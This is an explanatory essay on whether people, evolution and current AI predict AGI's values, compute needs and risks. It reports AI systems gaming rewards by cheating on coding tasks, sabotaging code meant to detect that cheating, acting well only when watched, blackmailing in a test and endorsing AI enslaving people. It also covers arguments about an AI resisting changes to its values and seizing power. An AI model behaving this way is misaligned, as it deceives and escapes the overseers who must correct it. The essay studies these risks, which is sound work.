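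The disagreement remains in more formal treatments. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) models a large number of planets, each with the same unknown probability of developing life. Under one of the two updating rules it considers, finding life on your own planet is no evidence about that probability. The example gives no clear reason to prefer either rule.

Someone who accepts SSA can still use facts that our existence didn't guarantee. Suppose we thought it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1% and on 100% of planets with observers. Finding it on Earth would make the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first, because people could have evolved without bats. Shulman and Bostrom apply the same reasoning to octopuses and crows. Since these animals evolved complex learning separately from our ancestors, evolving brains like theirs from the first nervous systems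 is probably not extremely hard. The step from there to human intelligence could still be hard. We also can't infer much from the absence of a second technological species on Earth, since the first one may usually prevent others from evolving.

The timing of human evolution is also evidence about how many hard steps intelligence requires. Suppose it requires $n$ hard steps in a row, each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing all of them by time $t$ is then roughly proportional to $t^n$. By one estimate, people appeared after about 80% of Earth's habitable period. Among planets where intelligence evolves, the share where it appears at least this early would be $0.8^n$, which is 21% for seven steps, 1% for twenty and about one in five billion for a hundred. So we can almost exclude a hundred hard steps but not seven. In this model hard steps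 also tend to be spread out in time, so at most one is likely to have occurred in the roughly six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

### Does selection hide how typical our design is?

The selection effect guarantees that observers see a planet where intelligence evolved, but not that they have brains like ours. Suppose we had fixed a definition of "human-like" in advance and thought it equally likely that 90% or 10% of evolved intelligences fit it. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), with all evolved intelligences as the reference class, finding that we fit the definition raises the probability of the 90% hypothesis from 50% to 90%. This is true however rarely intelligence evolves, because if every design became a million times harder to reach, each would still have the same share of the observers.

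SIA can give the opposite result. Suppose two hypotheses both imply nine human-like species in our region of the universe, but one adds a single species of another kind and the other adds 81. People are typical on the first hypothesis and rare on the second. SIA leaves the probabilities of the hypotheses unchanged because both imply the same number of observers like us. So in this example, our existence is evidence about typicality under SSA but not under SIA, even though it is strong evidence about difficulty only under SIA.

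Some physicists reject the idea that we should treat ourselves as a random sample. *Are We Typical?* (2007), by James Hartle and Mark Srednicki, calls it a selection fallacy to assume, without evidence, that some process picked us at random from a class of observers. They imagine a theory on which Jupiter's atmosphere contains far more intelligent beings than Earth does, and argue that it would be absurd to reject this theory without looking at Jupiter, just because it would make people atypical. *Typicality, Freak Observers and the Anthropic Principle of Existence* (2007) also finds no reason to assume that people are typical of all possible intelligent beings. It argues that if all we know is that humans exist, any theory that allows for us keeps roughly the probability it had before.

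*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) replies that anyone can gather evidence in a few minutes that they are typical. If you compare your blood type, hair colour and country of birth with the global figures, you will probably find that you mostly belong to the common groups. The paper then uses a thought experiment to extend this from people to observers on other worlds. The comparison between people is sound, but it relies on surveys of the human population. Nobody has surveyed other intelligent species, so humans could be a very strange species even though most people are typical humans.

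Even if we treat ourselves as a random sample, we are a sample only of species that ask whether they are typical. Suppose that half of all intelligent species are social, that 90% of the social ones but only 10% of the solitary ones develop science, and that only species with science ask this question. Then 90% of the species that ask it will be social, though only half of all intelligent species are. We should therefore expect to overestimate how common our traits are if they help a species to develop science. An AGI could skip developing science itself, since its engineers can give it the results of human science.

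A similar filter may have acted much earlier. Shulman suggests in a set of slides that the common ancestor of people, crows and octopuses may have had an unusually extensible brain architecture, which we observe because species without one rarely produce observers. Crows and octopuses would then owe their intelligence to the same luck as we do. Shulman and Bostrom add that if nervous systems evolve quickly but few kinds can be scaled up, whichever kind appears first may fill the available niches and keep out the rest. The timing of evolution on Earth couldn't reveal this, because most planets would get stuck with a kind that can't be scaled up. In that case, the similarities between human and animal brains would show what one lucky design can do, but not that most workable designs resemble it.

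### Are billions of people billions of data points?

Pope thinks people provide much more evidence about AGI than human evolution does, partly because there are billions of people, while the human species evolved only once. Each person has a slightly different learning process, set of drives and environment.

The trouble is that people resemble each other. Pollsters have the same problem when they interview everyone in one street, because neighbours tend to have similar incomes and opinions. If any two of $n$ measurements have a correlation of $r$, their average is only as precise as the average of

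$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent measurements. As $n$ grows, this effective sample size approaches $1/r$. With $r=0.5$, ten people are worth 1.8 independent cases and eight billion people are worth two. With $r=0.9$, eight billion are worth 1.1.

Here $r$ is the share of the variation among all general intelligences that comes from differences between designs rather than between individuals with the same design. Its value depends on the trait. Which language someone speaks is almost entirely a matter of experience, so if the same is true of other designs, $r$ is close to zero and people are a large sample of general intelligences. The amount of experience a learner needs may vary far more between designs than between people, in which case $r$ is close to one. We can't calculate $r$ by studying only people, because that requires at least two designs to compare.

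Billions of people are far more useful for finding out what causes what within the human design. Suppose person $i$ has a trait

$$x_i=m+d+e_i$$

where $m$ is the average over all designs, $d$ is how far the human design departs from it, and $e_i$ is what is particular to that person. Averaging over many people removes the $e_i$ but leaves $d$, so even a perfect census wouldn't tell us $m$. But $d$ cancels out when we subtract one person's value from another's. Researchers can therefore compare people with different childhoods and learn what effect the difference had, without knowing how unusual people are.

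A cause that has a certain effect in people may not have the same effect in another design. Even if thousands of experiments established precisely how much a lost night's sleep harms people's memory, we still wouldn't know whether an AGI needs anything like sleep. Understanding the mechanism might help where a larger sample wouldn't. Birds and cargo planes stay up by the same aerodynamics, so an engineer who understands the aerodynamics can predict what a much larger wing will do, even though no bird can lift a ton.

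Pope is therefore right that people provide evidence not available from evolution. The main reason is that researchers can compare people who had different experiences, and sometimes run experiments on them, but can't rerun human evolution with different selection pressures. The number of people is a less important reason.

### How much should convergence change the forecast?

A second design that arose independently could tell us more than another billion people. Artificial networks are the obvious candidate. Suppose we start with a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4, that only a few designs for general intelligence are within reach of evolution or engineers. We then find that a network resembles people in some specific way. If such a match has a 90% chance of occurring when few designs are within reach and a 30% chance when many are, the likelihood ratio is 3, and

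$$\frac{1}{4}\times 3=\frac{3}{4}$$

so the odds are now 3 to 4, a probability of 43%.

But a network that learned from human text might resemble people even if many designs are within reach. If this raises the 30% to 75%, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.2. The odds are then 1.2 to 4, a probability of 23%, so the match hardly changes the forecast.

These numbers are invented too, but they suggest how to weigh comparisons between people and networks. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield's transformers resembled people in one small task without seeing any human text. That resemblance should get a higher ratio than the biases a language model shares with us, which it could have learned from human text.

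Mismatches should be counted as evidence along with matches. On the first set of numbers, a failure to match has a 10% chance if few designs are within reach and a 70% chance if many are, so observing one would lower the probability that few are within reach from 20% to about 3%. Metamers that look like noise to people are a less decisive mismatch, because two systems could share a learning algorithm and still respond differently to strange images.

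We can multiply the ratios for several matches only if the matches are independent. Two independent matches, each with a ratio of 3, would raise the probability from 20% to 69%. If two language models trained on much the same web pages make the same human-like mistake, the second match adds very little evidence to the first.

### Choosing a reference class

All these calculations depend on which cases we count. The philosopher Alan Hájek explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that we can classify the same event in several ways, and that its probability can change with the classification. An insurer may find that nineteen-year-olds have many accidents and people in small villages have few, but have no customer who is both a nineteen-year-old villager and a trained ambulance driver. This problem is a well-known objection to frequentism, which defines probabilities as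 frequencies within a class. Hájek argues that the main rival interpretations, including the one based on personal degrees of belief, have versions of it too.

Insurers can cope with the reference class problem because they make many predictions. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, argue that statistical methods can greatly reduce the problem when someone predicts many individual probabilities at once, but can't solve it for a single case. An insurer can check its predictions against the accident rates of young drivers, rural drivers and every other large group, and correct them where they are wrong. Nobody can do this for the first AGI, which is a single case by definition.

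The usual reference classes for AGI are evolution, people and current AI. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* distinguishes between inner and outer algorithms, which are easy to confuse. When engineers train a program to play Pac-Man, the inner algorithm takes the screen as input and chooses moves, while the outer algorithm edits the inner one to make it play better. In human evolution, natural selection was the outer algorithm and the brain's algorithm was the inner one. So evolution is a natural comparison if engineers find the AGI's learning algorithm by a blind automated search, but not if they write it themselves.

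In the December 2023 post *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis rejects the third candidate. Ruthenis says that the fear of AGI came from observing people, who can pursue goals across many domains, deceive each other, and fight viciously over small differences in values. The worry is about more capable systems that can do the same. On this view, people and some human groups are the only known members of the relevant class, and if language models don't secretly plot, that shows only that they aren't in it. Ruthenis compares studying them to learn about AGI to studying gorillas' brains to win an argument about moral philosophy with a person.

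The argument depends on a sharp boundary between AGI and everything else. In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis defends such a boundary, holding that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, and that gaining it dramatically changes the system's internal workings. If abilities and ways of thinking instead change by degrees, we should be able to infer something about systems just beyond the boundary from a system near it. The rise in AI systems' scores on ARC-AGI-3 during 2026 looks more like fast progress than a single jump. This doesn't refute Ruthenis, who could reply that the benchmark's games don't measure general intelligence or that the systems crossed the boundary somewhere along the way. But the second reply would mean that some current AIs already have general intelligence.

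Ruthenis also has to rely on a single known design, and defines the dangerous systems as those in the same class as people. Such systems would by definition have whatever human traits the class requires, but engineers may not build them. A critic noted that one could just as well generalise from the facts that people tend to care about others and haven't destroyed the world. Ruthenis replied that this is a weaker generalisation, and that with so much at stake, developers should have to prove that an AGI won't share our dangerous traits. That burden of proof may be sensible when deciding what to build, but it doesn't make the traits more likely.

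In the comments on the post, one reader called the title's "nearly no data" overstated, arguing that careful experiments on current AIs could reveal a good deal about alignment. Ruthenis conceded that the title might not be the most accurate, and that current training provides some data on how rewards and the biases of gradient descent affect what a system learns. But Ruthenis still held that we have little evidence that an AGI will share the limitations of current models' thinking.

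This claim is much more reasonable, and under it current AI still counts as evidence about learning algorithms. It also suggests that we can use different reference classes for different questions about AGI. Networks trained by gradient descent are the best comparison for what gradient descent does, and people are the best comparison for how a mind with long-term goals behaves among other minds. The critic judged whether such a comparison is legitimate by whether the two things share a mechanism. We can use an electronic circuit to predict the motion of a spring because nearly the same equations govern both, though they have almost nothing else in common.

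## Does the way people acquire values predict how an AGI would acquire them?

People who expect an AGI to want the wrong things often use evolution as their example. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, including copies in relatives, and biologists call success at this inclusive genetic fitness. But hardly anyone tries to maximise it. People use contraception and adopt unrelated children, and few men donate to sperm banks. In a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, Yudkowsky concluded that training a system on an exact and simple objective doesn't make it pursue that objective in new circumstances, and said this is what happened in the only case we know about.

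On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Yudkowsky, gave the example of taste. A liking for sweet and fatty food led our ancestors to eat healthily, but then people invented Oreos and Doritos. The gap between what people pursued and what was good for them had been small, and new technology made it large. Soares expects the same of AI systems that seem helpful today. (Evolution also features in an argument about sudden jumps in ability, which is a separate question.)

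### Evolution didn't train anyone's values directly

Pope thinks this compares AI training with the wrong process. Evolution shaped the brain's learning process and reward circuits, which then produced values from each person's experience. If we knew everything about a woman's learning process, her reward circuits and what had happened to her, learning how her ancestors evolved wouldn't improve our prediction of her values:

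$$P(\text{values}\mid\text{learning, rewards, experience, evolution})=P(\text{values}\mid\text{learning, rewards, experience}).$$

An AI developer also chooses a learning process, a reward function and training data, and wants to know what values will result. So Pope thinks one person's learning is the closer comparison, and gives five reasons.

One argument for comparing AI training to human learning rather than to evolution is that the two are more alike. Gradient descent changes an AI's parameters directly, and within-lifetime learning changes a brain's synapses directly, but evolution can only change the genome, which has far fewer parameters than a brain or a large network. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, compare evolution to training a program that itself trains a network. The final network's quirks could easily be hard to predict from the outer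 program's goal, but this tells us little about a network that engineers train directly.

AI companies also do something like natural selection when they train several versions of a model and keep the best. But choosing one version out of 1,000 gives a company only about 10 bits of influence over the result ($\log_2 1000\approx 10$), while gradient descent adjusts billions of parameters at every step.

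Pope's next three reasons are about the amount of evidence. There are billions of people but only one human evolution, and the differences between people cover more of the space of possible learning processes. Researchers can also study how people learn today, but nobody knows exactly which selection pressures acted on our distant ancestors.

The fifth reason, which Pope considers extremely important, is that evolution couldn't have succeeded. Our ancestors had no concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so none of them could value it, and selection only works on traits that vary. In a standard formula from genetics, the change in a trait's average over one generation is

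$$R=V_A\beta$$

where $V_A$ is the heritable variation in the trait and $\beta$ is how strongly selection favours it. If nobody wants genetic fitness at all, $V_A$ is zero, and the average won't change however strong the selection is.

This explains why people aren't born wanting to spread their genes, but it doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky. Our ancestors had concepts of children, grandchildren and a family line, and some of them presumably wanted large families more than others did. Evolution could have made people want as many descendants as possible, but it mostly didn't, probably because sexual desire and love for one's existing children worked well enough before modern contraception. This is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares fear, since an AI with a cruder goal than the intended one can earn the same reward in training and behave differently later.

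Pope's point about concepts is more encouraging for language models, which learn what people mean by honesty from text before developers reward them for being honest. Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), accepts that a model can understand honesty without caring about it. But he thinks that having the concept so early makes it more likely that the model's motives will form around it. (Carlsmith is a philosopher who has since joined Anthropic.)

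Pope also gave rough weights to the evidence about how training objectives relate to values, with 60% on how people learn their values, 4% on evolution and 36% on everything else, such as economics, game theory and machine learning results. Pope hadn't thought very deeply about these weights. After learning more about inductive biases and deep learning theory, Pope moved a lot of the weight to machine learning results, but didn't give new figures. This makes sense, because researchers can now run experiments on the kind of system they want to predict.

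### What a person's upbringing predicts

Pope thinks people's values have a lot in common with the experiences they have found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably doesn't want a future without dogs, and Pope doubts that giving them great power would change this. But people don't simply pursue reward. Most people wouldn't press a button that stimulated their brain's reward circuits as much as possible but killed someone in their family. In this sense people are misaligned with their own reward function, but we can predict how from what they have come to love.

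Barnett and his co-authors, who founded Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers, go further and argue that with people you do get what you train for. A child who grows up in a culture where everyone thinks lending at interest is immoral will very probably think so as an adult. That seems right about the belief, but the adult may not act on it. The medieval Church taught that charging interest was a sin, and Italian bankers got around this by hiding the interest in the exchange rates on their loans.

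The effects of an upbringing can also fade. In a 2005 study by Laura Koenig and others, adult male twins rated how religious they were and how religious they remembered being as they grew up. Their shared home explained 56% of the differences in childhood religiousness but only 18% in adulthood, while the share explained by genes rose from 12% to 44%. The childhood ratings relied on memory, but the result suggests that genetic differences affect which of their parents' values people keep.

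Rewarding people for doing something can even make them want to do it less. In 1973 Mark Lepper and others promised some preschool children a certificate for drawing, which they all already enjoyed. A week or two later, those children spent about half as much of their free time drawing as children who had been promised nothing. Psychologists still argue about how general this effect is. Pope is right that rewards and experience strongly influence people's values, but nobody has a simple rule for predicting those values from the rewards.

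### How do people come to care about diamonds?

Turner and Pope suggest a way to learn from people without such a rule. When researchers get stuck on part of the alignment problem, they should ask how people deal with it. Turner's example is a puzzle, associated with Yudkowsky, about how to build an AI that makes as many diamonds as possible. This is hard even though a diamond is just carbon atoms in a particular arrangement. The AI might come to value the readings on its diamond detector instead, or its goal might stop making sense when it learns more physics.

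Some proposed solutions start from AIXI, the idealised agent with unlimited computing power. Turner objects that nobody has seen AIXI care about diamonds, but many people care about them. Some process in their brains made them care, so researchers could try to find out which concepts those people had to learn first and which reward circuits had to be active at the time.

People do seem to care about things in the world, not just their beliefs about them. A reader of Turner and Pope's post imagined two buttons, one that makes your dog happy but makes you believe it is sad, and another that does the reverse. Most people would press the first. The reader thought this shows only that people care about their current estimate of the dog's future happiness. But that would be good enough for an AI, which also has to act on its current estimates. Developers would be very pleased with a system that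 reliably chose the dog's happiness over a comforting false belief.

Another reader objected that people don't value diamonds for their chemistry, and that clever marketing made them a symbol of wealth. Prices support this, since laboratory-grown diamonds are made of the same carbon but sell for much less. The puzzle's definition therefore leaves out much of what buyers care about. Turner has since called diamond's precise physical definition a red herring.

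A more serious objection is that people treat each other well partly because they have roughly equal power. They treat animals much worse, and animals have far less power. Turner and Pope's side replied that some people care about animals, and that until we know how this happens, we can't say whether a similar process would work in an AI. Vegans show that a general intelligence can care about much weaker beings. But most people who grow up around animals continue to eat them, so an engineer who copied human learning without understanding it would have little reason to expect an AI that cared about beings much weaker than itself.

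We also don't know whether human values would survive if people could rewrite their own minds. One reader argued that our values look stable only because our abilities are limited, and that unlimited self-modification would remove most of those values. Pope partly agrees and expects that many people would harm themselves by modifying themselves recklessly. We have no direct evidence, because nobody has been able to edit their own brain in detail.

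### Approval reward

Byrnes also thinks that training an AGI would resemble learning in a single brain, but he is more pessimistic about the result. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes how he divides the brain into a system that learns and a mostly hardwired system that sets the learning system's goals and rewards. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes says the brain has dozens of innate rewards. Engineers could copy the learning system without copying any of these rewards.

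Byrnes thinks the most important thing they might leave out is what he calls approval reward. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), he gives the example of a person called Zoe. When you and Zoe are paying attention to each other, your brain rewards you if she seems to feel good and punishes you if she seems to feel bad. This then generalises to situations where you only imagine what Zoe would think. According to Byrnes, this is why people take pride in following rules when nobody is watching.

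Byrnes thinks approval reward also explains much of how people plan. He thinks people who save for three months to buy a car usually enjoy the saving itself, because they feel proud of it and can tell their friends, so they aren't just suffering now for a reward later. Approval reward can also make people comfortable with changing their values, if their friends would admire the change. An AGI without approval reward would have a reason to resist changes to its values. If it wants to cure cancer, it will also want to keep that goal until it succeeds, because losing the goal would make a cure less likely.

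Whether an AGI would have approval reward depends on how engineers build it. Language models imitate people, so they show some of the same behaviour, though researchers disagree about whether it will last as the models become more powerful. Byrnes takes no side because he doesn't expect language models to become AGI. He expects AGI to learn more like a brain, mainly through reinforcement learning. Such a system would have no approval reward unless programmers wrote it into the code, which they currently don't know how to do.

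Byrnes hypothesizes that the drive depends on a few small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a structure deep in the brain, but he hasn't worked out all the details. Another reader of Turner and Pope's post suggested that babies learn to please people because people feed and comfort them. If so, an AGI that depended on people during training might learn the same thing without a special drive. But it might stop caring about people's approval once it no longer needed them.

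Experiments on voles support the idea that a small inherited difference can change what an animal becomes attached to. Male prairie voles form lasting bonds with a partner, while male meadow voles usually don't. In 2004 Miranda Lim and others used a virus to add receptors for the hormone vasopressin to part of the meadow voles' reward system. The treated males then preferred to spend time with a familiar partner, even though the researchers hadn't redesigned how the voles learn. However, a vole's attachment to its mate is much simpler than a person's pride in being honest.

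### Two learners with the same algorithm

We can see how much the reward function matters by comparing learners that differ only in their reward functions. Suppose Ann and two robots repeatedly choose whether to keep a promise. Keeping it is worth 1 and breaking it is worth 3. All three start with no expectations and learn the value of each choice from prediction errors, as in temporal-difference learning. With a learning rate of 1/2, each has learned 94% of a choice's value after trying it four times.

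Ann also has an approval drive that adds 2 when she keeps a promise and subtracts 2 when she breaks one, whether or not anyone is there. The first robot has no such drive, while the second has an owner who presses a button that adds 4 whenever he sees it keep a promise. The table shows the values they eventually learn.

| Learner | Keep, watched | Break, watched | Keep, unwatched | Break, unwatched |
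|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Robot without a button | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Robot with a button | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Ann and the first robot learn in the same way and at the same speed, but Ann always keeps her promises and the robot always breaks them. A psychologist who had studied only Ann could predict the robot's learning curve but not its choices. So even if human learning is typical, studying people could still mislead us about what an AGI will want.

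The second robot is more worrying because it behaves like Ann whenever its owner is testing it. Byrnes uses a similar example, and expects that rewarding a robot when you notice it following rules would teach it to want to be noticed following them. A bigger reward doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the owner's button is worth $K$ and the robot thinks there is a probability $p$ that he is watching. It keeps its promise only if

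$$1+Kp>3.$$

With $K=4$ it needs to think there is more than a 50% chance that he is watching, and with $K=200$ more than a 1% chance. If it is sure that he isn't watching, no reward is large enough.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes considers whether people are really more like the second robot. When he is tempted to lie, he often imagines getting caught, and a far more powerful AI could be certain that nobody would catch it. But people also care what Jesus or a cartoon character would think of them, and being able to hide a lie from everyone else doesn't remove that motive. Byrnes concludes that some motives could survive extreme differences in power, but only if engineers set up the AI's drives in the right way.

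Copying human drives into an AGI could go wrong too. Byrnes thinks that a drive to make people feel good could, by itself, lead a powerful AI to strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. Approval reward pushes against this, because most people would hate it. But someone has to define whose feelings count. An AI with too narrow a definition might treat people as we treat bacteria, and one with too broad a definition might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

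People who lack some of these drives would provide a natural version of the two-learner test. Byrnes suggests that some sociopaths may lack approval reward, and people with strong psychopathic traits can have normal intelligence while caring little about others. This fits his view but isn't a clean test, because some studies find that people with these traits also learn less well from punishment.

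The table also assumes that the robot learns separate values for watched and unwatched promises. A real network has to generalise. If the robot's owner watches every promise during training, "keep promises" and "keep promises when watched" fit the data equally well. Which one the network learns depends on its inductive bias, so we need experiments to find out.

### How trained models generalise from reward

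In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and others fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which users asked for code and got code with security flaws they hadn't asked for. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, and sometimes said that AI should enslave people. The original model never did this. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment. It disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, even though the code was the same. *Nature* published the work in January 2026.

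Betley's team made the model broadly misaligned by training it to copy examples, but reward can have the same effect. OpenAI reported in June 2025 that a reasoning model became broadly misaligned after reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers. It also found that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred good examples could largely reverse the misalignment.

Anthropic's experiment from November 2025 was closer to ordinary training. Monte MacDiarmid and others gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating earned a reward. It learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Standard safety training on conversations made the model behave well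 in conversations, but it still often misbehaved on longer tasks that it did by itself. This resembles the robot that keeps its promises only when its owner is watching, though the model may have been responding to the type of task rather than to whether anyone was checking.

The researchers prevented most of this by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. It still cheated, but other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. People make a similar distinction. Someone who bluffs at poker every week doesn't usually become a liar, because bluffing is part of the game. But someone who gets away with cheating at work may start to see themselves as a cheat.

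In 2026 Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and others investigated why the models generalise so broadly. They trained models to give bad medical advice, and found that the models became generally misaligned unless the training also penalised changes to their answers on other subjects. Becoming generally misaligned fitted the data with a smaller change to the network than giving bad advice only about medicine. It may be simpler for a network that has learned about human characters to become a bad character than to become a good one with a single odd habit.

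Like people, the models seem to infer what kind of agent they are from what they do. But the models' generalisation is much more extreme. A programmer who leaves security flaws in code is unlikely to start praising dictators, and a few hundred good examples rarely reform an adult. The resemblance is also weak evidence that models and people learn values in the same way, because the models learned about villains from human text, where people who sabotage others in one way often do so in other ways too.

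Learners that have never seen human text can also acquire the wrong goal. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and others trained a program to play a simple video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end. It had learned to go right, which had always led to the coin in training, much as a liking for sweetness led our ancestors to ripe fruit. Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels made this mistake much less common. Both people and networks can therefore acquire goals that only coincided with reward, but engineers can vary the training data to separate the two, which evolution couldn't do deliberately.

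Yudkowsky and Soares see alien drives in incidents such as one model blackmailing people in a test, another cheating on coding tasks, and xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this behaviour is distinctly human, noting that Hitler was a person. They are right about MechaHitler. But cheating on a coding task is weak evidence of human-like motives, because almost any system that learns from reward will cheat if it finds a way.

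Yudkowsky and Soares also warn that we can learn little about a model's motives from its friendly behaviour, because companies train models until they act friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that we could raise the same doubt about a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office, since he might be planning to poison everyone. But we trust the coworker partly because we know a lot about other people who bake cookies. The two sides disagree about whether we can rely on that knowledge when judging an AI.

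### Would alien motives lead to catastrophe?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current methods will produce AIs with a complicated mix of strange drives. They think the world such an AI would most like contains almost nothing that people value, and that a superintelligent AI could take over and create it. Carlsmith finds it plausible that such an AI's favorite world would be that bad, but he doesn't think this is enough for catastrophe, because developers don't have to build an AI whose goals they would trust to shape the whole future. They can try to build one that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, and its motives for doing so needn't be very human.

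He imagines two AIs, one that cares about honesty and one that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept. Both are honest throughout training, and the one that cares about honesty is safe partly because it won't lie to gain power. The two concepts differ in some situations, but they may not differ in those where a lie would be dangerous. People's ideas of honesty also differ, and we can still trust more than one person. Similarly, image classifiers make mistakes that no person would, but many work well enough on new pictures.

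This argument works best if the AI uses its concept only to reject bad actions as they come up. Suppose it fails to recognise one dangerous lie in 1,000. If it considers a single dangerous lie, the chance that it fails to reject it is 0.1%. But if it searches through 10,000 different lies for one that serves its goal, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1-0.999^{10{,}000}\approx 99.995\%$$

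assuming that the errors are independent. Alignment researchers call this the nearest unblocked strategy problem, and the Italian bankers were solving a version of it when they found a way to charge interest without calling it interest. Carlsmith accepts that this is a real difficulty. He hopes to reduce it by limiting the AI's opportunities as well as shaping its motives, which is easier when the AI isn't yet far more capable than people.

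Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI with many drives will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so it will always want more resources. If it had 20 independent drives, each with a 10% chance of being impossible to satisfy, the chance of having at least one such drive would be $1-0.9^{20}\approx 88\%$. Carlsmith replies that wanting more resources is only one motive among several. An AI that would have to take large risks or break rules it cares about in order to take over might decide not to. This reply is much weaker if the AI is so powerful that taking over would be easy and safe.

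The main disagreement is about how much the dangerous situations will differ from the ones in training. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligent AI would constantly face radically new situations because it would have more options. They also think developers must get its motives right before it is powerful enough to defeat them, since they won't get a second try. Carlsmith thinks developers may be able to increase an AI's abilities while it has no opportunity to seize power, test it thoroughly, and only then give it more freedom. The coin experiment supports both sides to some extent, since the program pursued the wrong goal in a new situation, but a little variety in training helped a lot.

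Carlsmith still calls the prospect of relying on alien AIs extremely scary, and wants researchers to use the first highly capable systems to find a better method. His argument also implies that making an AI more human-like wouldn't by itself make it safe. If taking over is easy and helps with almost any long-term goal, an AI with ordinary human ambitions would have a reason to take over too. Most people wouldn't want a randomly chosen stranger to control every army on Earth, even though the stranger would have acquired values in the usual human way.

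## Does the human brain predict how much computation an AGI needs and how capable it can become?

A brain that weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on 20 watts is enough to make people generally intelligent. Since the 1980s, forecasters have used this fact to estimate how much computation an AGI would need, and therefore when engineers could afford to build one. The brain has also featured in arguments about how far and how suddenly AGI could surpass people.

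### The computation in a human lifetime

Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* and compared several ways of making the estimate. The main one counts signals between neurons. The brain has $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, and each receives an average of 0.1 to 1 signals a second. Reproducing the effect of each signal might take 1 to 100 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Multiplying the low figures gives $10^{13}$ operations a second, and multiplying the high ones gives $10^{17}$. Carlsmith thinks $10^{15}$ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, and that the chance of needing more than $10^{21}$ is less than 10%.

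A billion seconds is about 32 years, so a person who has reached that age has used roughly

$$10^{15}\times10^{9}=10^{24}$$

operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI used about $2\times10^{25}$ to train GPT-4, and that xAI used about $5\times10^{26}$ to train Grok 4. These are 20 and 500 human lifetimes. If the brain needs $10^{17}$ operations a second, they fall to a fifth of a lifetime and five lifetimes, and if it needs only $10^{13}$, they rise to 2,000 and 50,000.

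If the central estimate is right, a shortage of computation can't be the whole reason why GPT-4 fell short of AGI, because people develop general intelligence with a twentieth as much. But the comparison doesn't imply that Grok 4 should be as capable as a person, even though it used about 500 times as much computation. Carlsmith's figure is for running a system that does what a brain does, given the right software, which may be very hard to create. One Nvidia H100 chip can perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second at the precision companies use for training, so in 32 years it could do about as much computation as a person does by that age, but without the right software it wouldn't gain a person's abilities. The figure isn't a minimum either, since a system that works very differently from a brain might do the same tasks with less computation.

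### Cotra's anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used Carlsmith's work to forecast when someone would build transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. As Epoch AI explains, she treated the brain as a proof of concept and considered six "biological anchors", which are interpretations of how much computation went into "training" it.

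The lifetime anchor starts from the $10^{24}$ above. Cotra gave it only 5% of the weight, partly because artificial networks seem to need far more experience than people do. The evolution anchor counts the processing in every nervous system since the first neurons, which comes to more than $10^{40}$ operations. This would be relevant if engineers had to repeat evolution's search, but Byrnes gives a good reason to think they won't have to in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. Automated search works well for finding programs such as image classifiers, which take little compute to run and are too complicated to write by hand. It suits learning algorithms less well, because a single run can take weeks. Their principles are also fairly simple, so people have written all the well-known ones themselves.

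Cotra put most of her weight on anchors in between, which estimate the computation needed to train a network about as large as the brain with current methods. That amount depends on how long the network has to act before its performance can be judged, which she called the horizon. If the network uses $10^{15}$ operations a second and needs $10^{13}$ examples, training takes $10^{28}$ operations with a horizon of one second, about $4\times10^{31}$ with a horizon of an hour, and about $3\times10^{35}$ with a horizon of a year.

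Cotra combined the anchors with projections of spending, chip prices and improvements in algorithms. According to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, this gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### Would an AGI spend computation as a brain does?

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, says that people have been making such forecasts for decades and that they never work. His first example is Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs $10^{13}$ operations a second. Moravec expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010, and one did in 2008. Yudkowsky says Moravec predicted human-level AI for about the same date, but readers who checked Moravec's book found the phrase "Human equivalence in 40 years", which would mean 2028, so that forecast hasn't failed yet.

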